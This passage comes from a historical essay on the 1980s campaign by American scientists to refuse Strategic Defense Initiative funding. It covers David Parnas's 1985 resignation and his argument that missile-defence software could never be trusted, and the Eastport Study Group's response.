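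About 2,100 people signed the letter. Daniel Fisher, who co-wrote a 1987 letter to The Scientist about it, said the signers came from 81 laboratories, while Science for the People put the number of laboratories at more than 130. Signing the first letter committed people to less than the campus pledge did, but Ionson could not so easily call the signers irrelevant. J. Carson Mark, another sponsor, had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years and been in charge of designing new nuclear weapons there.

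### Whether a grant is an endorsement

The case for refusing depended on Mermin's claim that anyone who applied for SDI money helped to sell SDI. Kistiakowsky defended this claim against the university presidents in a talk published in the newsletter of the American Physical Society's Forum on Physics and Society (1986). She argued that a university takes part whatever its president says, because it signs the contract, houses the work and collects part of the money for overheads. If many scientists accepted grants, she added, SDI's officials would inevitably present this to Congress as strong university support.

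She also denied that SDI grants were ordinary basic research. IST's briefing paper listed 17 narrow research areas. IST offered individual grants only for short introductory periods, after which it expected the work to fit into a consortium or a larger programme. It judged proposals above all by their usefulness to SDI. The officials who promised unclassified work on campus had explicitly kept the option of classifying it, and the paper suggested that professors in charge, and possibly some graduate students, should get security clearances. Other federal support for basic research was falling, by about 8 per cent in a year on her figures. She feared that the funding would draw students into SDI's fields, and that on graduating they would have to choose between weapons work and a job that didn't use their training.

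Kistiakowsky's worry about students would apply to any large programme with a narrow military purpose, whether or not missile defence was a good idea. CPSR's leaders had said much the same about DARPA and Strategic Computing. The worry is therefore a reason to limit the Pentagon's share of research funding generally, and a pledge aimed only at SDI was an odd way to address it.

The argument that accepting a grant implied endorsement was specific to SDI, and a senior Pentagon official unintentionally strengthened it. At his Senate confirmation hearing on 25 July 1985, Donald Hicks, who became the undersecretary of defense in charge of the department's research, said that he was not particularly interested in seeing its money go to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research". Physics Today reported that Robert Park, the American Physical Society's director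 of public affairs, repeated the remark at a meeting on SDI the following April. The universities were telling their critics that a grant implied no political position, but Hicks had said that he would prefer to fund people who did not oppose the department's aims.

The remark also raised the possibility that signers could lose much more funding than they had pledged to refuse. A physicist who gave up SDI money on principle might lose a Navy contract as well because of what Hicks thought of outspoken critics. However, Hicks was stating his own preference, and it would take evidence of cancelled or refused grants to show that the department acted on it.

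### Academic freedom and the duty to defend

Jack Ruina, an MIT electrical engineer who had once directed DARPA, had deep doubts about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he accepted that most campaigners were asking their colleagues to take a political position, rather than asking their universities to, as they might have done in the 1960s. He thought this was harmful too. Academics depend on one another's judgement for publication, grants and promotion. He argued that they should judge each other's research on its quality, and that the academic enterprise was too fragile for them to start judging "what cause is just" as well.

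The organisers could reply that signing was voluntary and that nobody lost a job or a laboratory for declining. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, had no sympathy for the petition, but he told Physics Today that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted to do SDI work. He added that some of SDI's opponents at Cornell had at first wanted to ban the research from the campus, and he believed they gave up the idea because a ban would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. The Tufts faculty did vote for a ban in the autumn of 1985, asking the administration to refuse approval for SDI proposals, but the university's president opposed them.

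Ruina's objection applies much more strongly to a ban, which takes the decision away from people who disagree, but it also has some force against the pledge. Physics Today noticed an "evident desire" among the petitioners to put moral pressure on colleagues who were thinking of applying, and in a department like Princeton's, where three-quarters of the physicists had signed, the others must have felt it. But a graduate student and a postdoctoral researcher had started the campaign at Cornell, and neither had any power over a professor's career. The pressure Ruina described would fall hardest on junior people whose seniors had signed, and nobody seems to have recorded how often they faced it.

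Ruina's principle also protects the signers. If researchers should be free to choose their sponsors without justifying the choice to colleagues, they should also be free to refuse one and say why. He disliked the second half of the pledge, in which signers encouraged others to join them. But arguing publicly that a grant is wrong seems bound to put some pressure on the people who hold one. Ruina's position therefore seems to leave scientists free to argue about SDI but not about taking its money.

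Other critics said that the scientists were refusing to help defend their country. In *A Disquieting Refusal*, a dissent from the Crimson's editorial, Michael Nolan saw SDI as a chance to protect cities in a nuclear attack. He thought it ironic that physicists called the task impossible after scientists had put a man on the moon, and he warned that government would grow weak if every technical elite refused to cooperate with elected leaders. Supporters of SDI at a seminar in Washington that November made the moral point more carefully in a statement that Thomsen also reprints. They found defence "morally preferable" to a standoff in which each side threatened the other with offensive weapons, and they expected the standoff to become more dangerous as missiles grew more accurate and more countries acquired them.

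The signers answered the moral point by arguing that a defence which failed to protect anyone would only encourage both sides to build more missiles. If they were wrong about that, their refusal would be much harder to justify, so their case depended heavily on the technical and strategic claims in the pledge's opening paragraph. Nolan's comparison with the moon landing does not help his side much, because Soviet engineers would have years to find ways round a missile defence, whereas no opponent was working to make the moon landing fail. The scientists were not overruling the elected government, which could still fund anyone willing to do the work, and Gronlund admitted to the Los Angeles Times that "lots of people" still were. They said openly that they hoped to persuade the public and Congress.

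Arno Penzias, a Bell Labs physicist and Nobel laureate, raised a different objection. In 1985 he refused to sign a statement against SDI from the Union of Concerned Scientists, although Robert Wilson, who had shared the prize with him, signed it. "The only defensible position for a scientist is to await the data," he told Physics Today, and he thought it dishonest to use his credentials against a programme he had not studied. Thomsen suggests a milder standard, under which signers need not be experts on missile defence but should have read several papers or heard several talks by experts, and should have considered more than one view. Many pledge signers must have met that standard by 1986, though the 2,800 graduate students and 3,700 professors cannot all have done so.

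Penzias's argument is about speaking, so someone who accepted it could still quietly decline SDI money. It is weaker as an argument for doing SDI research, because a scientist who doubts that a project can work does not have to join it to find out. Colleagues who applied for the money often said it would pay for good research whatever became of the weapons, an excuse Parnas rejected.

Supporters of SDI were slow to organise. In the autumn of 1985 neither Kogut nor Ballantyne expected a counter-petition. Ballantyne thought SDI researchers were not under threat, and Kogut thought few physicists would want to defend the idea in public, even if they were interested in the money. By May 1986 supporters had formed the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, with Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University as acting chairman. Its members told a Senate subcommittee that it was "unscientific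 and unwise" to oppose SDI hastily at such an early stage of research. About 90 scientists joined, roughly half of them physicists, including John Wheeler and Harold Agnew.

### What the pollsters found

A petition counts only the people who agree strongly enough to sign. To find out what physicists more broadly thought, the Union of Concerned Scientists hired the polling firm Peter D. Hart Research Associates, which telephoned 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's 1985 directory and interviewed each for about 25 minutes. The Union opposed SDI, but it published some results that did not support its position along with those that did.

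By 54 per cent to 29, the physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction. Their answers about what to do next varied with the stage of the work, as Physics Today reported in June 1986:

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |

In a random sample of 549, chance can shift a single percentage by about four points either way and the gap between two answers by about eight. The physicists' margins against deployment and for laboratory research are far too large to be explained this way. The six-point gap on testing could be due to chance, so physicists may have been evenly split on it.

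Two-thirds of respondents thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, and 83 per cent agreed that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures, while 11 per cent disagreed. More respondents believed than doubted that a defence could protect hardened targets such as missile silos. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI, which partly answers Penzias, though people who oppose a programme may also be more likely to read up on it. The respondents do not seem to have been reflexive opponents of Reagan, since 47 per cent approved of his general performance and pluralities approved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber.

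The general public was more hopeful. In a CBS News and New York Times survey in January 1985, 62 per cent of Americans said a Star Wars system could work and 23 per cent said it could not. In November the figures were 58 and 27 per cent.

The poll supports the organisers' claim that most physicists disliked SDI, but it also shows that few objected to the kind of work IST was offering to fund on campus. A physicist could consistently want the government to fund laboratory research but decline to do it personally, perhaps because of Ionson's publicity. Many others must have wanted a smaller programme that stayed in the laboratory. The open letter from the industrial and government laboratories was probably closer to the average physicist's view than the campus pledge.

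The poll also makes it remarkable that 57 per cent of faculty in the top 20 departments signed the pledge. Among physicists in general, 54 per cent thought that SDI was a mistake, and a person could think so without promising to refuse its money. So the leading departments must have been more hostile to SDI than the profession as a whole, which included many people in industry.

Two surveys of the National Academy of Sciences produced even more lopsided results, but one deserves little weight because William Shurcliff, the retired Harvard physicist who ran it, opened his letter by telling members that SDI was "doomed to failure". He wrote to all 1,505 members living in the United States, and about a third replied, 461 against the programme and 20 for it. Cornell's Institute for Social and Economic Research surveyed 663 members in relevant fields more carefully. According to The Scientist,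 78 per cent of respondents strongly doubted that SDI could produce, within 25 years, a system that would survive attack and cost less to extend than the missiles needed to overcome it. Sixty per cent wanted to cut its annual budget to $1.5 billion or less.

Some scientists made their own versions of the pledge, including 29 atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, whose version LeBlond (1986) brought to Canadian readers' attention in *Letters*. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society later voted on five resolutions, nearly twice the usual turnout in elections for its officers. Fifty-seven per cent voted for a resolution that the society would lend no support to Star Wars and that nobody representing it would seek SDI funding. Individual mathematicians could still apply for grants.

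The members also agreed, by two to one, that military funding in general "may skew and ultimately injure mathematics in the United States", and they urged one another to work to increase the civilian share of funding. The campus organisers had never asked physicists or computer scientists to object to military funding as a whole.

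## David Parnas's resignation and his case against the software, 1985

In June 1985, while Gronlund and Wright were taking their petition round the Cornell physics faculty, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDIO advisory panel. With his resignation letter he sent eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever have good reason to rely on the software for a missile defence. American Scientist and Communications of the ACM published them later that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). Parnas had written weapons software for the Navy and had no objection to defence research, so Ionson could not dismiss him as irrelevant to SDI, as he had most of the campus signers.

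### A Navy consultant

Parnas trained as an electrical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and had published widely cited papers on software since 1969, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *David Lorge Parnas*. By 1985 he was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. He was also an American citizen with secret clearances and a consultant to the Office of Naval Research, Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*.

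Parnas began working for the Navy in 1971, when it asked him to review the design of a new computer. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with the Canadian Peace Magazine, he recalled finding the design "incredibly inept" and joining scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in trying to stop it. Persuading senior officers took several years, because contractors and civil servants thought the computer would advance their careers. During this time, Parnas became a part-time employee of the laboratory.

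In 1977 the laboratory and the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, California, asked Parnas to show that academic methods for organising large programs worked. Academics had recommended these methods for years, but military programmers had mostly ignored them. Parnas was to demonstrate them by writing a second version of the navigation and weapon-delivery software for the A-7 fighter-bomber. The project was supposed to take two to four years, but his team was still working on it in 1985. By the time SDIO wrote to him, he had spent more than eight years on real-time aircraft software and had already told one military sponsor that its project was a waste of money.

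### The panel and the letter

SDIO approached Parnas in May 1985 and appointed him on 5 June to its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. According to Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, the panel was to recommend a research programme that would solve the computing problems of a defence in space. SDIO paid each member $1,000 a day. Mohr counted nine members, while the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported ten.

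Parnas went to the first meeting, spent about two weeks writing and resigned on 28 June. His letter, preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)*, gave two reasons: the kinds of system that SDIO was considering could not achieve its stated goals, and SDIO was the wrong organisation to fund and run the research. He wrote that he could not "in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort". Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Parnas thought they had a duty to reply that they had "no technological magic" for it.

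Parnas also warned SDIO about the advice it would get from other software experts. He was sure that some would disagree with him, but he thought that many of them saw the programme as a "pot of gold" and that others enjoyed hard puzzles and did not mind whether the work produced anything useful. He admitted to liking money and puzzles himself. This is the weakest part of the letter, because a consultant who profits from a programme may still be right about it, and Parnas had given himself a ready explanation for any disagreement. His warning was still a good reason for SDIO to look for reviewers who had nothing to gain.

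On 2 July Parnas sent the letter and essays to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and ten days later the New York Times reported his resignation. Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who had appointed Parnas, told Mohr it was "probably true" that existing programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He added that SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to find new techniques, and that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. *Science* magazine reported that the resignation had exposed a controversy among computer scientists. John McCarthy copied that passage into a note, *Statement on SDI* (1985), now in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford computer files.

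By September Parnas's letter had reached the White House. Jack Matlock, of the National Security Council staff, attached it to a memo for John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser, who was about to meet an Army officer advising SDIO. Matlock wrote that Poindexter had "a particular interest in the software aspects" of the programme. Nothing in the memo suggests that the letter changed anyone's mind. The panel carried on without Parnas and reported in December.

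Parnas gave up his fee and his place on the panel but kept consulting for the Navy, so he was not refusing all military money. He told Peace Magazine that he had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised to keep them. A few weeks after the resignation, Donald Hicks told senators that he would rather not fund outspoken critics of the Pentagon's aims. Parnas was a very outspoken critic, so his experience suggests that the Pentagon did not always act on that preference. He was also unusually well established, and a junior researcher might have fared worse.

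### Why software surprises the people who write it

Engineers in older fields had long noticed that software was less reliable than their own products. Parnas began with this observation and traced part of the difference to mathematics. Traditional engineers work mostly with analog systems, which they can describe with continuous functions. In a continuous function, a small change in input produces only a small change in output. If a steel beam holds ten tonnes and then eleven, an engineer can be confident that it will hold ten and a half, as long as she stays within the beam's normal operating range. She can therefore test a few loads and infer how the beam will behave under those in between.

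Software testers can't assume that similar inputs will produce similar behavior. A program is a discrete-state system, which means it moves between separate states, and changing one digit of the input can make it behave completely differently. For example, a program that stores a count in sixteen bits may work for every number up to 32,767 and then read 32,768 as a negative number. Tests at 32,000 and 32,700 would not reveal the error.

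The discrete systems that engineers built before computers had few enough states to test them all. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but its makers build it from many copies of small circuits and test those circuits exhaustively. Programmers seldom have a reason to repeat code this way, so testing every case soon becomes hopeless. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 585 years.

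Parnas described two ways to reduce the problem. Programmers can divide a program into small modules simple enough to analyse completely, and they can use mathematical logic, which does not require continuity. He thought both helped, but that people still could not foresee all the ways the modules would interact, and that the logical expressions describing a program were often harder to understand than the program. He called the difference between software and other engineering fundamental and did not expect better technology to remove it.

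Yet people relied on software every day in 1985, and Parnas used his essay on conventional programming to explain how. Most programmers learned to "think like a computer", writing down what the machine should do first, then next, and so on. This works for small programs, but a program with branches and loops can reach the same point by many routes, and the programmer has to remember all of them and what the data mean on each. When several computers work at once, there is no single sequence to follow. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle flight that had failed to start because the wrong combination of sequences occurred.

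Programmers get by with this method through trial and error. They spend at least as much time testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy managers. Users then find more errors and learn to avoid them until the programmers produce a better version. Parnas thought even the military software in daily use was probably not correct.

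All this is true of software in general, so it cannot by itself show that a missile defence was a bad idea. But it does show that software becomes reliable through long use by people who can report the errors and live with them in the meantime. A program that has to work well the first time cannot become reliable that way.

### Six features of a missile battle

In his essay on why the SDI software would be untrustworthy, Parnas listed six features of the battle-management software and explained how each would affect the people writing it.

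Parnas argued that the programmers would have to write software to aim weapons without knowing their targets. They would need to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles, and those assumptions would determine how the program recognised a target, how often it took measurements and how it filtered out noise. Soviet engineers would try to make warheads and decoys hard to tell apart, and they could keep some of their changes secret until the day of the attack. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" to follow. That summer, Smith had described the gap between a designer's model and the world, using the example of a radar that mistook the moon for an attack. The radar's error was accidental, whereas Soviet designers would be trying to deceive SDI.

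The programmers also would not know which of their own machines would still be working, because the attacker would try to destroy parts of the network of computers, sensors and weapons. Engineers had made some progress with "fail-soft" programs, which keep running when components break. Parnas had seen these succeed only where past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile attack would meet none of these conditions. The failures would not be independent, for example, because the attacker would choose which satellites to hit and would hit them together.

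Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before it was needed. Parnas knew that after even a minor change to military aircraft software, engineers ran extensive tests on the ground and then flew the aircraft in conditions close to combat, and errors still appeared in battle. A comparable test of a missile defence would need a mass launch of missiles and decoys and a simultaneous attack on the defence itself. Without such a test, he wrote, "no knowledgeable person would have much faith in the system."

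Parnas also argued that a nuclear war, which would last about thirty minutes, would leave no time to find and correct errors in the software. Programmers often corrected military software in the field. The Navy flew them out to ships by helicopter, and Parnas had seen or heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He thought software became reliable only through such corrections.

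Many of the calculations would have strict deadlines. To track a missile, a computer has to repeat the same calculation at regular intervals, and a late answer is useless because the missile has moved. If each missile needs ten updates a second and each update takes a thousandth of a second, one computer can track a hundred missiles, and adding another would make some updates late. Programmers normally work out the heaviest possible load and build a schedule for it into the program. They could not work out that load for a missile attack because they could not predict the number of targets or surviving computers.

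Finally, the software would be larger than any ever written. Most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, which different teams would keep modifying for years after deployment. Each change could affect the connections with other parts. Ten parts that all exchange data have 45 connections to check, and twenty have 190.

Parnas did not rank the six features, but they are not equally damaging. He admitted that many other military programs had strict deadlines, and large programs with many changing parts were common, though never on this scale. The lack of a realistic test and the lack of time for repairs matter most, because together they rule out the trial and error that other large programs depend on. Simulation is a poor substitute for a realistic test because the targets are unknown and the state of the network is uncertain. Anyone who simulates an attack has to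 guess what the decoys will look like, and will probably make the same guess as the people who wrote the software.

### How many tests would be enough

A short calculation gives a sense of how much the missing tests matter. It is an illustration and does not come from Parnas.

Suppose that SDIO could stage full mock attacks, that the results were independent of one another, and that the software had the same unknown probability of failure, p, in each. The chance of n attacks in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes would be a remarkable piece of luck if p were large, so the run is evidence that p is small. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of p that would have made the run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives, which they call the 95 per cent upper bound, is the solution of

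(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 mock attacks without failure. At one a week, that would take 58 years. The approximation is poor when n is very small, so the table uses the exact equation.

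| Mock attacks without a failure | Highest failure rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With no realistic trials, the test record is equally consistent with software that always works and software that always fails. At 95 per cent confidence, one success would rule out only failure rates above 95 per cent. Testers would need 59 successes in a row to show even that the software fails less than one time in twenty.

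The real position would be worse. Each time the programmers corrected an error they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to start counting again. The calculation also assumes that the real attack would be like the mock ones, but a Soviet planner who knew about the tests would look for the kind of attack that the testers had left out.

SDI's engineers could have learned something by testing individual sensors and weapons, firing at a few test missiles and simulating the rest. But they would have had to judge how closely the real battle would resemble their tests, and they could not have checked that judgement before the war. Although engineers who have built many similar systems can often make such judgements well, Parnas replied that nobody had built a similar system.

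### Whether better methods could help

Offutt had asked for new methods, and four of the eight essays concern the ones people most often proposed. Parnas started with his own field, software engineering, and his project for the Navy. His team wrote complete requirements before designing anything. It then divided the program into modules that each hid one design decision from the people working on the others, and specified each module precisely. After eight years the team had shown that military programmers could work this way, but not yet that the resulting program would be reliable and also fast and small enough for the aircraft.

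The team also found that the methods depend heavily on experience. To divide a program sensibly, designers have to know in advance which decisions they will face, and they usually know this only if they have built something similar. One module, meant to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape from the rest of the program, proved unexpectedly hard to design because nobody had made one before. Most of the modules in a missile defence would also be new. Parnas expected new programming languages and tools to bring some improvement, but no breakthrough.

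"I am not a modest man," Parnas wrote, and added that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and did not expect twenty years of research to change this. Readers have to take this partly on trust, since he may have understood software as well as anyone and still have been wrong about what other people would invent by 2005. His point about experience is stronger, because it would still apply to a much better programmer.

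Parnas distinguished two meanings of artificial intelligence. Some people meant any use of computers for problems that had previously needed human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but found that it used ordinary scientific methods, which mostly solved one particular problem and were hard to transfer to another. Others meant rule-based programming, in which researchers ask experts for their rules of thumb, turn these into a program, and add another rule when the program fails on some case.

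Parnas considered rule-based programs dangerous. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and a program that grew by adding rules was hard to understand and predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional ones. He had read that the success story everyone cited, a program that configured VAX computers, had become a nightmare to maintain. He also argued that there were no experts whose rules could help with missile defence, and asked whether anyone alive could look at missiles in flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

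His argument about the missing experts is the more convincing of the two, because it does not depend on how good rule-based programming might become. His general dismissal of AI, that it bears the same relation to intelligence as artificial flowers do to flowers, was a witty remark about the AI of 1985 but proved little about what later methods could do. However, his complaint that a program built by trial and error is hard to predict applies to much more than rule-based programming.

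Automatic programming was the hope that people would write only a specification, a description of what they wanted, and a computer would produce the program. Parnas traced the idea to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who imagined a machine that would punch the right holes in paper tape when a programmer typed a short code. People later used the same term for languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the one then in use. Better languages had made programs more reliable by reducing the detail programmers had to handle. But people also made mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they lacked the information to write one they could trust.

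The lack of a specification was also his main objection to mathematical proofs of correctness. Like Smith, he pointed out that a proof is little help if the specification is wrong. He added that the programs he had seen proofs for were all under 500 lines, a tiny fraction of what SDI would need, and that long proofs only their author has read often contain mistakes. The most practical techniques, he said, worked only for programs that did one thing at a time. In twenty years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

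### Impossible to build, or impossible to trust

In 1985 Parnas did not always distinguish between two claims, that the system could not be built and that nobody could be confident it would work. In his preface to the essays he wrote that many computer scientists believed systems of this sort "cannot be built", and he told the Los Angeles Times that he did not believe anybody was going to build one. But he ended the essay on the six features by predicting that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

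The claim that no one can build a working system is much harder to defend. Programmers might write ten million lines and, through skill and luck, make no serious mistake about the Soviet attack. Nothing in the eight essays shows that this is impossible. The argument about discrete states shows only why errors are likely and hard to find, and the argument about experience shows only why designers would probably make bad decisions.

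The six features do support the claim that nobody could know that the system would work. Without a realistic test, programmers who had succeeded would have had no more way of knowing it than programmers who had failed. When Mohr interviewed him, Parnas called this the worst problem of all: "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it." He made this his main argument in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), arguing that people would never trust software they could not verify through actual use, and that the United States could not abandon deterrence for a defence it did not trust.

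This last step explains why Parnas called SDI's goals unattainable in his resignation letter. Reagan wanted to free Americans from the fear of nuclear weapons, and a defence can do that only if people trust it. A president who suspected that the software might fail would keep the missiles, so an untrustworthy defence could not meet Reagan's goal even if it worked.

Parnas's argument is strongest against the programme that Reagan had described on television. It applies less to a defence meant only to strengthen deterrence, as the Pentagon described it in its report to Congress, because the United States would still keep its missiles. Parnas also thought the software would very likely fail, and Herbert Lin of MIT told Mohr much the same, saying that "no program works the first time." This judgement rests on experience of how often large programs fail, and people with different experience could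 reasonably estimate the odds differently.

In December Parnas repeated his case to a Senate subcommittee (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). He told the senators that the United States could have no confidence that the software would ever work, whether the design was decentralised or centrally controlled. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories and the computer scientist Danny Cohen, who both served on SDI panels, disputed this at the same hearing.

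### Good research as an excuse

Several people had told Parnas they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. He devoted the eighth essay to this argument. The Cornell engineer who saw SDI as a way to pay for growing semiconductor crystals was making a milder version of the argument, and many other grant holders probably thought the same.

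Parnas raised the moral problem in a few sentences. The American people and Congress were willing to spend huge sums because someone had offered them hope of a defence, and he asked whether it was honest to take the money without sharing that hope. He said he was no expert on moral questions and declined to answer, though the answer was fairly clear. He had promised to avoid politics, and probably thought he would be more persuasive as an engineer.

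Parnas argued that SDIO was a bad way to pay for research. Over nearly twenty years he had watched the Pentagon spend millions on projects of no technical merit. He had seen contractors write long reports that nobody used, and separate groups do almost the same work without knowing about one another. Some contractors took approaches they thought unwise because their customers asked for them, and those customers supported ideas they did not understand because they thought the contractors believed in them.

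He blamed this on the people who made the funding decisions. Good research depends on choosing a problem that is both important and solvable, and he thought only successful researchers and experienced builders could judge this. The Pentagon employed both, but kept the researchers in its laboratories and considered the builders too valuable to spend time reading proposals. The decisions therefore often fell to people who had failed at research or had gone into administration straight after their education. He called them technocrats, though he granted that most were honest and hard-working.

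Parnas considered SDIO a typical case, with the added fault of being too busy promoting its programme to judge the research. No member of its panel on battle-management computing had built battle-management software, and the panel had no experts on trajectories or pattern recognition. All of its members stood to gain if SDI continued. Parnas recommended that teams of scientists and engineers manage any worthwhile research as part of a broader programme, since its results would be useful far beyond missile defence.

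His evidence here is much thinner than in the technical essays. He relied on his own experience, which was long but mostly with the Navy, and made no systematic comparison with the National Science Foundation or with other countries' methods. He also claimed that the government was already spending more on software research than anyone could use well, which few of his colleagues would have accepted. The Pentagon had also paid for his own project on the A-7, which he considered worthwhile. But the argument he was attacking still fails, because if the research was good, the government could pay for it without pretending that it would lead to a missile defence.

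The campus organisers also wanted researchers to refuse SDI grants, because Congress would take the applications as support for the programme. Ionson did boast to Congress about the number of applicants, but Parnas's objection did not depend on this. He objected to the grants because they rested on a claim he believed to be false, and because most of the money would be wasted.

### What an engineer owes the public

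In 1982 Suchman had asked whether CPSR should oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Parnas in effect answered that engineers do wrong by taking money for a project they know will not work. He developed this view in later articles, including the German essay *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") (Parnas 1987), whose subtitle describes it as a view of professional responsibility.

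A student web page at Stanford University paraphrases Parnas's advice as three rules. Professionals are responsible for their own actions, they cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and they must make sure they are solving a real problem. The last rule connects the ethics to the eight essays. An engineer can do excellent work on an interesting puzzle for SDIO and still break that rule if nobody could use the result to stop missiles and the public is paying for it in the belief that it would help stop them.

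An engineer who sincerely believed that the software could work could work on SDI without breaking this rule, so the rule does not support a general boycott. Parnas seems to have had other people in mind. He told Peace Magazine that scientists who knew Reagan's version of SDI was not real had repeatedly said to him, "but it is good for my laboratory". Old friends had written to him suggesting that any way of getting more money for their research was legitimate. He thought they said such things without embarrassment because everyone around them took the attitude for granted. He is the only witness to these conversations, but the argument he rebutted in the eighth essay was common.

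Parnas's politics changed between 1985 and 1987. In 1985 he insisted that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". In January 1987 he told Peace Magazine that he wanted no more contracts with the American military, because it was not "a force for security in the world". He described himself as one of the "voluntarily blind" whose eyes SDI had opened. His case against the software does not depend on his motives, so anyone can check it even if he held these political views all along, as a supporter of SDI might suspect.

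Parnas never became a pacifist. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country because he thought they inevitably harmed innocent people. He would consider work that made smaller countries more secure, and he approved in principle of accurate weapons that could strike armed forces without harming anyone else. He admitted that this might seem inconsistent and asked what his interviewer would do if a superpower were about to attack Japan's cities with nuclear weapons and there were a harmless way to stop it.

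CPSR gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award for professional and social responsibility in 1987, according to his curriculum vitae. He was president of Science for Peace from 1990 to 1993, but he was sceptical of the peace movement. He told Peace Magazine that it mostly talked to itself and that when 60,000 people marched in Vancouver, the day began and ended with 60,000 people. He wanted the marchers to talk to the voters who had stayed at home.

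## The replies to Parnas and the record since

The panel that Parnas left in June 1985 met for 17 days that summer and reported to SDIO's director in December as the Eastport Study Group. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) was the most careful answer Parnas received, partly because the group's members agreed with much of what he had written about software. Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California chaired the panel, and other members included Charles Seitz of Caltech, Alan Smith of Berkeley and Richard Lipton of Princeton, a former student of Parnas.

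### What the Eastport group thought feasible

The group concluded that the hardware and software technologies needed for battle management "could be developed within the next several years". But its members expected no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines of code without an error, and they warned SDIO that AI, automatic programming and program verification would not be sufficient on their own. Parnas had said much the same in his essays, but he concluded that nobody could trust the resulting software, whereas the group concluded that SDIO should redesign the defence until its software was simple enough to trust.

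The group thought SDIO's contractors were doing the opposite. The Pentagon had traditionally bought weapons first and added the system to control them later. The Fletcher Study had warned against this "applique approach" to missile defence in 1984. Ten contractors produced designs for SDIO early in 1985, and those who briefed the group had planned their sensors and weapons in detail but assumed they could add battle management quickly for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. Most had also copied the Fletcher Study's central database, with a file on every object in the sky, although the study had warned that it was not a design manual.

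The group judged that most of the proposed designs had enough sensors and weapons but were infeasible, because they needed overly complex software and nobody could test them adequately. In February 1986 SDIO circulated the report with a memorandum agreeing that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part that would take longest. By then, critics and official advisers agreed that the designs SDIO had studied would probably fail.

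The group had less evidence that a better design would succeed. It reported some preliminary analysis and small simulations, and otherwise relied on its members' "firm conviction" that good designs existed. It admitted that no analytical method could establish whether a large program was feasible, so it wanted SDIO to pay for several competing prototypes, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and to be ready to throw some away. Prototypes were a sensible reply to Parnas's objection that designers could not make good decisions about a system unlike anything they had built before, but no prototype would be tested against a real Soviet attack.

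### A loosely coordinated defence

The group favoured a design that resembled a military chain of command. A few satellites passing over a launch site would form a "battle group" and combine their sensor readings perhaps every hundredth of a second. They would send a summary to higher levels, where an update every second or so would be enough. The group reasoned that missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals, so distant events do not affect a satellite's next shot. It disagreed with the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which had written that a missile defence would have to respond "as a single organism".

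Designers had wanted tight coordination mainly so that two satellites would not shoot at the same missile while another escaped. The group simulated satellites that chose their targets independently, using only their own sensors. These needed about 20 per cent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles, but engineers could test each satellite or battle group separately and infer that the whole would work. The group compared this with the American offensive force, which nobody had tested in a full-scale war either. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to hit in an attack, because a fault in one does not generally cause a fault in another.

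The 20 per cent figure may not hold for every kind of defence, as a simple model (not the group's own) suggests. Suppose that satellites fire S shots at M missiles, choosing targets at random, and that every shot hits. Each missile's chance of escaping is about e^(−S/M). Uncoordinated satellites therefore need about −M × ln(1 − f) shots to destroy a share f of the missiles, while coordinated satellites need only f × M.

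| Share of missiles to be destroyed | Extra shots needed without coordination |
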